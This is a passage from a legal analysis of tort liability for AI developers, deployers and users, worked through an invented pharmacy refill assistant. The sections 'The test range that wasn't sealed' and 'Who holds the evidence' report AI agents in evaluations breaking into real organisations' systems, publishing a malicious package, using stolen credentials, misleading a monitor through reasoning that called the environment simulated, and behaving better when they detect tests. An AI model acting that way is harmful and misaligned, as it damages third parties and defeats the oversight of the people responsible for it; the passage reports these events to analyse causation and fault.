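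Changing the deployment avoids most of this problem, because the software firm can add the question about other medicines to its own assistant without affecting anyone's letters. The developer may sometimes have an equally narrow fix, such as a filter that acts only on medical conversations, and the patient's lawyers should look for one before proposing retraining.

### A design that nobody drew

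Ramakrishnan also objects to what jurors would be told to consider. Training finds a model's weights by trial and error, so the real complaint against a developer may be that it didn't test the model enough before releasing it. Under California's jury instruction 1204, jurors would consider the cost and disadvantages of an alternative design. He argues that this is at best a roundabout way of asking how much testing the developer should have done, and at worst confusing.

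Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, answers that a product claim can rely on developers' choices, from cleaning the training data to testing the model. That is true, and a plaintiff can usually plead negligence too, but Ramakrishnan points out that courts often don't let juries separate the two claims. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court said that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing a Chevrolet Blazer if the design was not defective. A developer that won on design defect would argue that the negligence claim had to fail as well. The plaintiff would need to make clear from the start that the carelessness lay in the decision to release the model, not in its design.

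This difficulty matters much less when the mistake is in the deployment. People wrote the refill assistant's prompt and chose which records to connect, so the jury can compare their design with a real alternative.

### Control after release

A developer that hosts its own model keeps control of it after release, so many of the mistakes it can make occur at that stage and involve staff rather than the model. If employees ignore an alert that a customer is misusing a sound model, a different model design would not have helped.

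Ramakrishnan shows how hard it becomes to say what counts as a product when part of the monitoring is automatic. The developer in the refill case might have a second model that scans customers' prompts for danger but misses the instruction to keep patients away from pharmacists. If the scanner is part of the service that the software firm buys, a flaw in it may be a product defect. If it runs separately, reviews all the company's models and never interacts with them, it looks like an internal tool that nobody has bought. The patient's rights would then depend on a detail of the company's engineering. In negligence, the court can ask whether the developer's monitoring, by people and software together, was reasonable.

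Sharkey replies that product law already applies after a product is sold. She relies on the continuing duty to warn and on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that the makers of equipment such as turbines could have to warn about asbestos parts that other firms supplied. On this reasoning, a developer that learns customers are retraining its image generator on child abuse images may have to warn or add safeguards.

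*DeVries* is of limited help to the refill patient. It was a maritime case, and its duty to warn applies when the product requires the dangerous part and the maker has no reason to think users will realise the danger. A model needs some instructions, but not an instruction to avoid pharmacists, and the software firm knew it had connected no patient records. A duty to warn is also narrower than a duty to monitor customers or cut them off.

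### People who never chose the product

Product liability grew out of protecting buyers, and some of its tests still depend on what buyers expect. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser that the bombers had allegedly used. A federal appeal court rejected their defect claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The court did not consider the expectations of the victims, who weren't farmers.

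AI developers face similar conflicts. A model that refuses to make sexual images disappoints some users but protects the people whose faces others would have used in them. In the refill case, the drug interaction could make the patient drowsy, and the patient's car could hit a cyclist who has no expectations of the pharmacy's software.

The law already partly addresses this objection. California has let bystanders sue in strict product liability since 1969, and courts applying the risk-utility test can count the cyclist's injuries along with the patient's. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid the consumer-expectations test for harm to strangers, but a weak reason to abandon product liability. Ramakrishnan still worries that a focus on consumers influences judges even when they apply other tests, which he says has happened in lawsuits against gun makers.

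### Negligence or product liability?

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence should be the main form of liability for developers, with product liability at most a supplement. Negligence covers thefts, internal use and free releases, and it lets courts consider benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. He accepts that it has two serious weaknesses and proposes a remedy for each.

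One weakness is that negligence law mostly ignores purely financial and emotional harm. If a carelessly tested sales agent defrauds a consumer, the consumer may have no negligence claim against the agent's developer, because there is no general duty to avoid causing financial loss. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be fraud, or another intentional wrong, if a person did them. He cites a New York decision that let the victim of an investment banker's fraud sue the bank for careless supervision.

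The other weakness is that proving carelessness inside an AI company is expensive. Ramakrishnan's solution is a "behavioural malfunction" rule. If a chatbot told an obviously delusional man that his mother was plotting to kill him, and he attacked her, she could show a jury the conversation, and the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction might mean behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort in a human, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. He thinks the rule is needed partly because many independent experts used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access.

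The rule gives the right answer here only if the court applies it separately to the model and the finished assistant. The refill model followed an ordinary instruction and had no record that contradicted it, so there is no malfunction from which to infer that its developer was careless. The finished assistant dispensed a dangerous combination, which violates a clear expectation of any pharmacy, so the patient's claim against the software firm could reach a jury without an expert.

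The risk of blaming the wrong party is greater when bad behaviour looks like the model's own. A companion app might instruct its chatbot to agree with whatever users believe, and a transcript of a conversation with a delusional user wouldn't show that instruction. A court should read the system prompt before it infers anything about the model's developer. The developer might still be at fault, since a well-trained model should refuse to confirm a delusion whatever the app's instructions, but the app's maker would be responsible too.

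Sharkey argues for product liability partly from history. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let an injured driver sue a carmaker with which he had no contract, and the law later adapted to mass production and to complicated goods such as drugs. Her stronger argument is that liability produces information. The Food and Drug Administration can't anticipate every side effect when it approves a drug, and lawsuits push manufacturers to keep testing and report what they find. Until legislators regulate AI, she argues, product liability could push AI developers to do the same.

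Ramakrishnan thinks liability can also discourage testing, because a test that reveals a danger gives plaintiffs evidence, and a company that releases the product anyway may have to pay punitive damages. Drug makers can't easily avoid learning about dangers, because the FDA requires trials before approval and reports afterwards, but AI developers in the United States face much weaker requirements. Sharkey's example is good evidence for combining liability with regulation, which she favours in the long run, but weaker evidence for relying on liability in the meantime. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that negligence has the same problem, and he ends by calling for regulators who can check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

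### Treating the model as an employee

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Several scholars would extend this rule, called vicarious liability, to AI systems. Air Canada came close to arguing the opposite in the *Moffatt* case. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes the tribunal as saying that the airline had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Even if the chatbot were a person, the airline would still be liable for it, as it would be for a member of staff. California has since barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

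The employee comparison works badly for a sound model because it makes the company's liability depend on whether the model was careless. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks whether a mushroom is edible, eats it and falls ill. A court might call the model negligent if it invented its answer, but the model may have behaved reasonably if it relied on a faulty database that its developer had supplied. The developer would then escape vicarious liability, although supplying a bad database is the more obvious human mistake. Much the same problem arises with the refill model, which did nothing unreasonable with the information it had.

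A defender of vicarious liability could reply that the assistant should be compared to a pharmacist. A pharmacist whom the chain told to refill a prescription without seeing the patient's record would ask for the record or refuse. By that standard the assistant was careless, and the chain would have to pay without any inquiry into who wrote the prompt, which is an advantage for the patient. The rule would also probably spare the developer, because when one employer lends a worker to another, courts generally hold the one who controlled the work responsible.

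Judging a model against human performance becomes circular as AI spreads. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a diagnostic model that nearly all doctors use. Comparing its error rate with theirs is uninformative, because their errors are mostly the model's errors. Many tasks, such as running every system in a house, also have no human equivalent to compare against.

Rhode Island's legislature has considered a version of this idea. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a bill, then in committee, that would make developers liable for injuries to non-users if the AI's conduct would be negligent or intentional in a human. The bill would also presume that the AI had whatever state of mind the claim required, unless the developer proved otherwise. The cyclist could use such a law, but the refill patient couldn't, because the patient used the assistant. The cyclist would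 be suing the developer, even though the software firm made the mistakes.

### Strict liability for any harm

The simplest regime would be strict liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they had been. The law professor Gabriel Weil is a leading supporter of this approach for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan, who disagrees with him, reports two of his main arguments. First, some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Second, even if the developer was careless, for instance by testing too little, the victim may be unable to prove that more testing would have prevented the injury.

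Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large unexplained risk can itself be negligent. He also notes that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation once carelessness is clear.

Whoever is right about emergent behaviour, neither of Weil's arguments applies to the refill case. The precaution is obvious, and the patient can show that an interaction check would probably have caught the combination. Strict liability would mainly add the developer as a defendant, although the developer had no way to connect the patient's record. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case in which a university copies a developer's model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay for a misdiagnosis unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. He compares this to *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which the California Supreme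 Court refused to hold the makers of sound parts liable for other companies' asbestos, partly because they could hardly insure against the hazards of every product used alongside theirs.

Strict liability could also make models less useful. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone misuses an answer, but earns nothing extra when an answer helps someone, it will train the model to say too little. Weil proposes that the government subsidise AI development that benefits others. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't change this decision, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model discussed doses.

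Zachary Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, adds that AI covers many activities with different levels of risk, since a treadmill with AI is much less dangerous than a demolition robot. He also doubts that any theory of tort could justify a separate system for AI. If strict liability applied to the refill assistant, the patient would recover damages automatically from its makers, but would have to prove carelessness if a human pharmacist had made the same mistake.

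In an article on insurability, Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health insurance, so liability insurance often covers the same loss again and the public pays for both through higher prices. According to the article's abstract, strict liability would leave people worse off unless its safety benefits exceeded this extra cost. The duplication is smaller where health insurers can reclaim their payments from the victim's award.

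Strict liability is also weaker for very large accidents because a developer can pay only so much. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better here, using the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The last two columns below show what his figures imply under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected payout, capped at $5 billion | Developer's total cost |
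|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would reduce the expected damage by $1.8 billion. Under negligence it could avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer would choose it, because it would cost $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives an incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures it doesn't, because that programme costs $200 million. If courts insisted on it, the developer would go back to the basic one. In this example, therefore, negligence moves the developer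 at most from the basic programme to the advanced one.

### Europe's single test

European product law judges defects by a general safety standard instead of sorting them into three categories. Under the 1985 directive, a product was defective if it did not provide "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". The new directive keeps that test and also treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it.

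The Directive's single test avoids several difficulties in American law. The Directive treats software and AI as products even when companies deliver them as a service, as Segura and Lanphear note. It also applies when a company puts a product into service, which can include the first commercial use of a product that was never sold, so it could cover a pharmacy chain that built its own assistant. The test refers to "a person" rather than a consumer, so it covers the cyclist. When a maker keeps control of a product after release, courts can judge its safety as of when that control ends, which suits a model that the developer keeps updating.

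A European court also wouldn't have to decide whether an assistant that was running an old prompt by mistake had a manufacturing defect or a design defect. The patient would argue that anyone is entitled to expect a pharmacy's refill system to check for dangerous drug combinations, and would not have to propose an alternative design.

The drawback is that the test gives companies less guidance. A software firm can estimate what an interaction check costs and how many injuries it prevents, but it can't calculate what people are entitled to expect. Judges must decide what the public may reasonably demand, and those in different countries may decide differently. They may weigh costs and benefits anyway, without a rule requiring them to compare the product with a particular alternative. The Directive also requires courts to consider whether a product intended to prevent damage failed to do so,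 which could revive what Geistfeld calls the perfection tax on safety filters.

The test is clearer for finished applications than for general-purpose models. People can have definite expectations of a refill assistant, but it is much harder to say how safe they are entitled to expect a model to be when it also writes letters, repairs software and has no information that it is being used in a pharmacy. The court would have to ask what the developer had said the model could do and which uses the developer should have foreseen. No court has yet had to answer that question under the new rules.

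## How can a court tell whether the model or the deployment caused the harm?

In a tort case over a defective product or a careless company, the injured person must prove that the defect or carelessness existed and that it caused the injury. In the refill case, the software firm could say that a better model would have asked about other medicines. The developer could answer that a model can't detect an interaction without the patient's record, and the pharmacy chain could blame both.

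### More than one cause

Courts usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the injury would have happened if the defendant had acted properly. To prove that the defendant's conduct was a cause, the plaintiff must show a probability above 50% that proper conduct would have prevented the injury.

An injury can have many but-for causes. The refill patient would have been unharmed if the software firm had added an interaction check, and also if the pharmacy chain had tested the assistant and refused to use it. Lawyers call these concurrent causes, and neither company can avoid liability by blaming the other. A court therefore has to decide separately for each company whether its mistake made a difference, rather than choose between the model and the deployment.

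The test fails when either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the software firm leaves out the interaction alert, and the pharmacy chain gives its pharmacists only twenty seconds to approve each refill. A hurried pharmacist would have dismissed the alert, and a pharmacist with more time would have had no alert to read. Each company can truthfully say that correcting its own mistake would have changed nothing. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts generally treat both fires as causes, because otherwise the owner could not recover damages from anyone. They are less consistent when both mistakes are omissions, as when a garage fails to repair a car's brakes and the driver never tries to use them.

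### Which part of the conduct was careless?

The patient must also show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her side had to connect the disease to the overdose and not just to the drug, because a normal dose might have caused it too.

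Weil argues that this requirement may leave victims of careless testing unable to prove their case. Suppose a developer carelessly skips some safety tests, and its model later gives someone dangerous advice. The victim has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem, that the developer would have acted on the results, and that its changes would have prevented that advice. If a jury put those probabilities at 70%, 80% and 80%, the chance of all three would be about 45%, so the victim would lose even though each step was likely.

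Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed proof of causation when the ordinary rules would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz*, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and the California Supreme Court made the motel disprove causation. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain didn't turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was gone. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although a search might not have found the sailor alive.

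Jurors also usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to help prove causation. Ramakrishnan's reply is therefore persuasive when a developer rushed out a model after ignoring warnings. It is less persuasive when the carelessness was slight, because judges have less reason to be generous. And it doesn't help the refill patient against the developer unless the developer was careless. The same limit applies to *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. The court made each hunter prove that he hadn't caused the injury, but only because both had been careless.

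### The swap test

An expert can measure how much the model and the deployment each contributed to the harm by replacing only the model, then repairing only the deployment, and finally changing both. The figures below extend the invented refill example and show serious injuries per year.

| | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment as built | 4 | 3.6 |
| Deployment repaired | 1 | 0.8 |

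The repaired deployment has an interaction check and gives the model the patient's record. Because it has the record, the better model prevents a fifth of the remaining injuries here, instead of the tenth assumed earlier for an assistant with only the check.

Repairing the deployment and replacing the model together avoid 3.2 injuries, but the credit for each change depends on which comes first. If the firm repairs the deployment first, the repair avoids 3 injuries and the better model then avoids 0.2. If it replaces the model first, the better model avoids 0.4 and the repair then avoids 2.8. Averaging over the two orders credits the repair with avoiding 2.9 injuries and the better model with avoiding 0.3. Economists call each average a Shapley value.

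A court would be more interested in the one patient who is suing. If nothing sets this patient apart from the others, the repair would have had a 3 in 4 chance of preventing the injury, which is enough to meet the but-for test. The better model would have had only a 1 in 10 chance of preventing it. US courts reason similarly about toxic chemicals, and many ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk of the plaintiff's disease.

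The expert could improve on these averages by replaying the patient's own request. Suppose the original assistant completes the refill without a warning in 950 of 1,000 replays, and the assistant with the repaired deployment does so in 20. The repair would then probably have prevented about 98% of such injuries ((950 − 20) ÷ 950 ≈ 0.98). If a better model in the original deployment fails in 850 replays, the better model would probably have prevented about 11%. These calculations assume that the repair never turns a safe answer into a dangerous one. If the repaired assistant asks a new question, someone also has to guess how the patient would have replied.

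A fair replacement is harder to arrange than the table suggests, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity that helps companies isolate a fault in an ordinary supply chain. They add that different inputs can produce the same output, so a court can't identify the source of a dangerous answer from the answer alone. The developer's and the software firm's experts would each object that the other side had tested a model in an assistant tuned for a different one. Both sides should probably have the chance to adjust the prompt before the comparison.

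### Why a share of the risk isn't a share of the fault

Based on the averages, the model accounts for about 9% of the avoided injuries, but that doesn't make the developer 9% at fault. On the costs assumed earlier, the better model wasn't worth its price, so a reasonable developer needn't have supplied it, even though it would have prevented some injuries.

The result also depends on which alternatives the experts choose. If the "better" model refused every refill, it would prevent all 4 injuries, and averaging over the two orders would attribute 2.5 of them to the model. The law limits this manipulation by requiring a reasonable alternative, and a swap test needs the same requirement.

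Averaging can also hide a legal difference. Consider two versions of the refill system, each with 4 injuries a year.

| | Better model only | Repaired deployment only | Both changes | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injury needs both faults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 each |
| Either fault alone is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 each |

Each fault is a but-for cause of every injury in the top row, but neither is in the bottom row, where the patient has to rely on the two-fires rule. The average is the same in both rows, so an expert should give the court all four results from the swap test, not just the average.

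Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also propose a graph that maps the causal links among developers, fine-tuners, deployers, users and AI systems. It would also record features of the AI, such as its safety architecture, as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. The graph could help a jury see every possible cause, including those no defendant mentions. Jurors would still need something like the swap test to learn how much each link mattered.

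### What experiments on AI agents have found

Engineers already run comparisons of this kind to improve systems in which several AI agents work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) changed the setup of ChatDev, whose agents play the roles in a software company, while keeping the same model. On a set of small programming projects, success rose from 25% to about 34% with clearer role instructions, and to about 41% with a reorganised workflow. On a standard coding test where ChatDev already scored about 90%, the same changes added less than two percentage points. The setup mattered most where the work was hard to coordinate, so a swap test on easy tasks could greatly understate a bad deployment's effect.

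The same researchers read more than 150 records of failed tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types. A little over 40% involved the system's specification and design, about a third involved poor coordination between agents, and the rest involved inadequate checking of the result. The first figure doesn't measure the deployer's share of fault, because it includes cases where agents disobeyed clear instructions that a better model might have followed.

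Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to find the exact point where a task went wrong. They collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and defined a "decisive error" much as a court defines a but-for cause. An agent's mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If a task contains several such mistakes, they blame the earliest.

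Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and at first disagreed about some of them. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. On logs from a hand-built system, no method found the right step more than about 9% of the time. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025) reports better results from having a model propose a correction and predict what would have followed, which found the right step in 47% of the automatically generated cases and 29% of the hand-built ones. Models have improved a great deal since these studies, but a party offering such a tool as evidence would have to show its current accuracy. US federal judges must exclude expert evidence that rests on unreliable methods.

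Higher accuracy wouldn't solve the main problem with using these tools in court. Zhang and colleagues look for a mistake among the actions in the log, but the missing patient record in the refill case isn't an action. A tool that had to pick an agent and a step would attribute the harm to the refill assistant for completing the order, although the software firm made the mistake. Blaming the earliest error doesn't match the law either, since a later mistake can be just as much a cause.

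### The test range that wasn't sealed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gives a detailed real example of harm caused by both the model and the deployment. In the evaluations, Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

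In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment ...".

Anthropic revised that verdict in September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three in depth. In July it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its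 actions. Anthropic concluded that its models' reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task and that they had acted recklessly.

The September assessment also includes two sets of experiments that resemble the halves of a swap test. In one, Anthropic tested different models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If those rates held in the real incident, replacing the model would have prevented the harm about 60% of the time. They may not hold, because the software running the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The two better models were also newer, so a plaintiff would have to show that Anthropic could have built something comparable earlier.

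In the other set, researchers kept the same model and changed what it was told. They reran Claude Opus 4.7 from points in an incident where it had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

| What the model saw | Reruns in which it acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| The original material | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | About 67% |
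| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| A forceful note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model had already identified the company as real, but it lacked a clear statement that the company was off limits. None of the original prompts specified which systems were in scope, which is strong evidence that a specification error helped cause the attack.

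This is weaker evidence that one more sentence in the original prompt would have prevented the harm. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other incidents it studied closely. The Opus 4.7 session ran to about 2,000 actions, so an instruction at the start might have had little effect by the end.

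The misconfiguration was a but-for cause of all the incidents, since a sealed network would have kept the models away from real systems. The models' behaviour was probably a but-for cause of at least some of the harm. Irregular seems to have only a weak argument that a reckless model broke the chain of causation between Irregular's mistake and the harm to the victims. Sealing the network was meant to stop a model with orders to attack from attacking outsiders, and courts rarely excuse a defendant when the danger it should have guarded against occurs.

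A victim who blamed Anthropic's training would face Weil's problem. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with a few exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls removing those exercises a mistake. In tests at the time, the difference between the two versions was within normal variation. A later experiment with a broader set of exercises reduced biased reasoning from an average score of 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, which supports the claim that better training was possible. But if the careless act was choosing the wrong version, the victim would have to prove that the rejected version would have left PyPI alone, and the experiment doesn't show that.

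### Foreseeable to whom?

Even a but-for cause creates liability only if the harm was of a kind that the defendant could reasonably foresee. Defendants will describe what happened as narrowly as possible. Anthropic could say that nobody expected a model to mistake real security scanners for actors in a simulation, and the company had in fact never tested an exercise with mixed signals and no permitted solution. A plaintiff would describe the same event as an attacking agent getting loose on the internet, which is an obvious danger.

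*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the exact causal path was novel or obscure. This fits the usual rule in negligence, under which the general type of harm must be foreseeable but the precise way it comes about need not be.

Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, choose the right level of description by drawing on system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to the conditions in which a system operates. They treat an AI hazard as a set of social and technical conditions rather than a single wrong output with a single technical cause. These conditions include what the system allows people to do, the setting in which they use it, and how the organisations around it divide the work. Different companies can foresee and control different conditions, so each owes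 a different kind of reasonable care.

In the refill case, the software firm could foresee that an assistant without records would miss drug interactions, and the pharmacy chain could foresee that many of its customers take several medicines. The developer could foresee that some customers would write careless prompts, though not necessarily this one. Nobody could have predicted which patient would receive which dangerous combination. A court that followed Fraser and Suzor would ask what each company should have done about the condition it knew of, without needing to determine why the model produced particular words.

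If courts described the conditions very generally, the approach could make developers liable for every customer's mistake, because any developer can foresee that some customer will make one. Developers would then lose the protection that suppliers of sound parts normally have. Courts could sensibly require a description specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Pharmacies may connect the model without patient records" is specific enough because a developer could respond with a warning or a check, but "someone may misuse the model" is too general to suggest much.

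### Who holds the evidence

All of these methods depend on records, and the patient has almost none. The software firm has the prompt and its earlier versions, the pharmacy chain has the dispensing records, and the developer has the model and perhaps copies of the requests. In Anthropic's incidents, the two affected organisations it had reached by July hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own transcripts, and its first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the fourth incident.

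Even investigators invited by the developer can struggle to reconstruct what happened. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted no information important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. But the transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough investigation requires running the models involved, reproducing the behaviour, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. A US plaintiff can ask for similar access through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence.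 Discovery usually starts in earnest only after the case survives a motion to dismiss, and the company may have retired the model by then.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead the people reading the logs. Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and about half when the reasoning was removed. Jurors might be misled in the same way, so they should hear evidence of the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

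The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness of reconstructions. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model may behave better when it detects a replay. The developer's expert could then honestly report a failure rate that was too low. Replaying real logged requests with realistic data should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

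How a developer releases its model also affects the evidence. Ramakrishnan observes that a company serving a model through its own interface can log how people use it, while victims of an attack that used downloaded weights may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to release the weights, which is riskier. He thinks negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury can find that releasing them was careless.

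Under Article 9 of the European Union's new product liability directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would matter for thousands of pages of logs.

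Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds several presumptions that the defendant can rebut. A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant doesn't disclose evidence the court ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

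In the refill case, these rules would help the patient most against the software firm. Dispensing a dangerous combination may count as an obvious malfunction of a pharmacy assistant, and an injury from a drug interaction is typical of an assistant that doesn't check for interactions. The developer would have a strong reason to disclose its logs, since they would show that the model never received the record. If it refused, the court would presume that its sound model was defective. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has at its disposal, so a developer that had deleted its logs under an ordinary privacy policy might have nothing to hand over. The patient would then depend on the other companies' records or on a separate legal duty to keep logs.

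## How is fault divided when several parties share it?

Suppose the refill patient proves that three companies were careless and that each one's carelessness helped cause the injury. In most states the jury then assigns a percentage of the fault to everyone involved, including the patient. Jurors consider both how careless each party was and how much it contributed to the harm, so they can't just copy the percentages from a swap test.

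In the example below, the patient's loss is $500,000 and the jury settles on these shares.

| Party | Share of fault | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | 60% | It held the patient's record and never tested the assistant |
| Software firm | 25% | It told the assistant to avoid referrals and left out the interaction check |
| Developer | 5% | Its guidance for health applications didn't mention drug interactions |
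| Patient | 10% | The patient ignored the interaction warning on the packet |

Another jury might reverse the first two. The developer's share reflects its guidance, not the model, which was sound.

### From percentages to payments

Under comparative fault, the patient's own share reduces the award, so the patient can recover at most $450,000. In most states, a patient who bears more than half the fault (in some, half or more) recovers nothing. A few states, including Maryland, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which even a 10% share would normally defeat a negligence claim.

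States differ more on who has to pay the $450,000. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer owes $25,000 even if the others can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole award from any one liable defendant. If the pharmacy chain and the software firm are insolvent, the developer pays $450,000, which is eighteen times its share.

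Many states use a rule between the two. Texas generally applies joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half the fault. California applies it to economic losses such as medical bills, but not to pain and suffering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) list several states that divide an insolvent party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In one California case they cite, shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. The table assumes that only the developer can pay.

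| Rule | Developer pays | Loss left with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $25,000 | $475,000 |
| Joint and several liability above 50% fault | $25,000 | $475,000 |
| Unpaid shares spread over the developer and the patient | $166,667 | $333,333 |
| Joint and several liability for economic losses only (if these are $200,000) | $195,000 | $305,000 |
| Full joint and several liability | $450,000 | $50,000 |

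The argument for the last rule is that someone has to bear the risk that a careless company can't pay, and it should be another careless company rather than the injured person. The argument against it is that a 5% share is a finding of minor fault, and the developer would be paying mainly because it is rich. Spreading the unpaid shares is a compromise, but in this case the patient would bear twice as much of them as the developer, because the patient's share of the fault is 10% and the developer's is 5%.

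These rules also affect how companies choose their customers. Under several liability, the developer has little reason to ask whether a small software firm could pay for a serious mistake. Under joint and several liability, it might demand proof of insurance before letting the firm build a pharmacy application. That would protect patients but make it harder for small firms to enter the market.

### How contracts move the loss

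A defendant that pays more than its share can generally recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. If all three companies are solvent and the patient collects the full $450,000 from the developer, the developer can claim $300,000 from the pharmacy chain and $125,000 from the software firm.

Contracts can then shift the loss again. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can claim from the other. Suppose the software firm accepted the developer's standard terms, which require the firm to indemnify the developer for any claim arising from the firm's application. The firm also promised to indemnify the pharmacy chain, capped at $100,000.

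| Party | Loss under the verdict | Loss after the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Software firm | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Developer | $25,000 | $0 |
| Patient | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The software firm bears half the loss, even though the jury gave it a quarter of the fault. Nothing changes for the patient, who didn't sign either contract. The developer's indemnity might also fail, because courts often refuse to read such a promise as covering a company's own carelessness unless the wording is clear.

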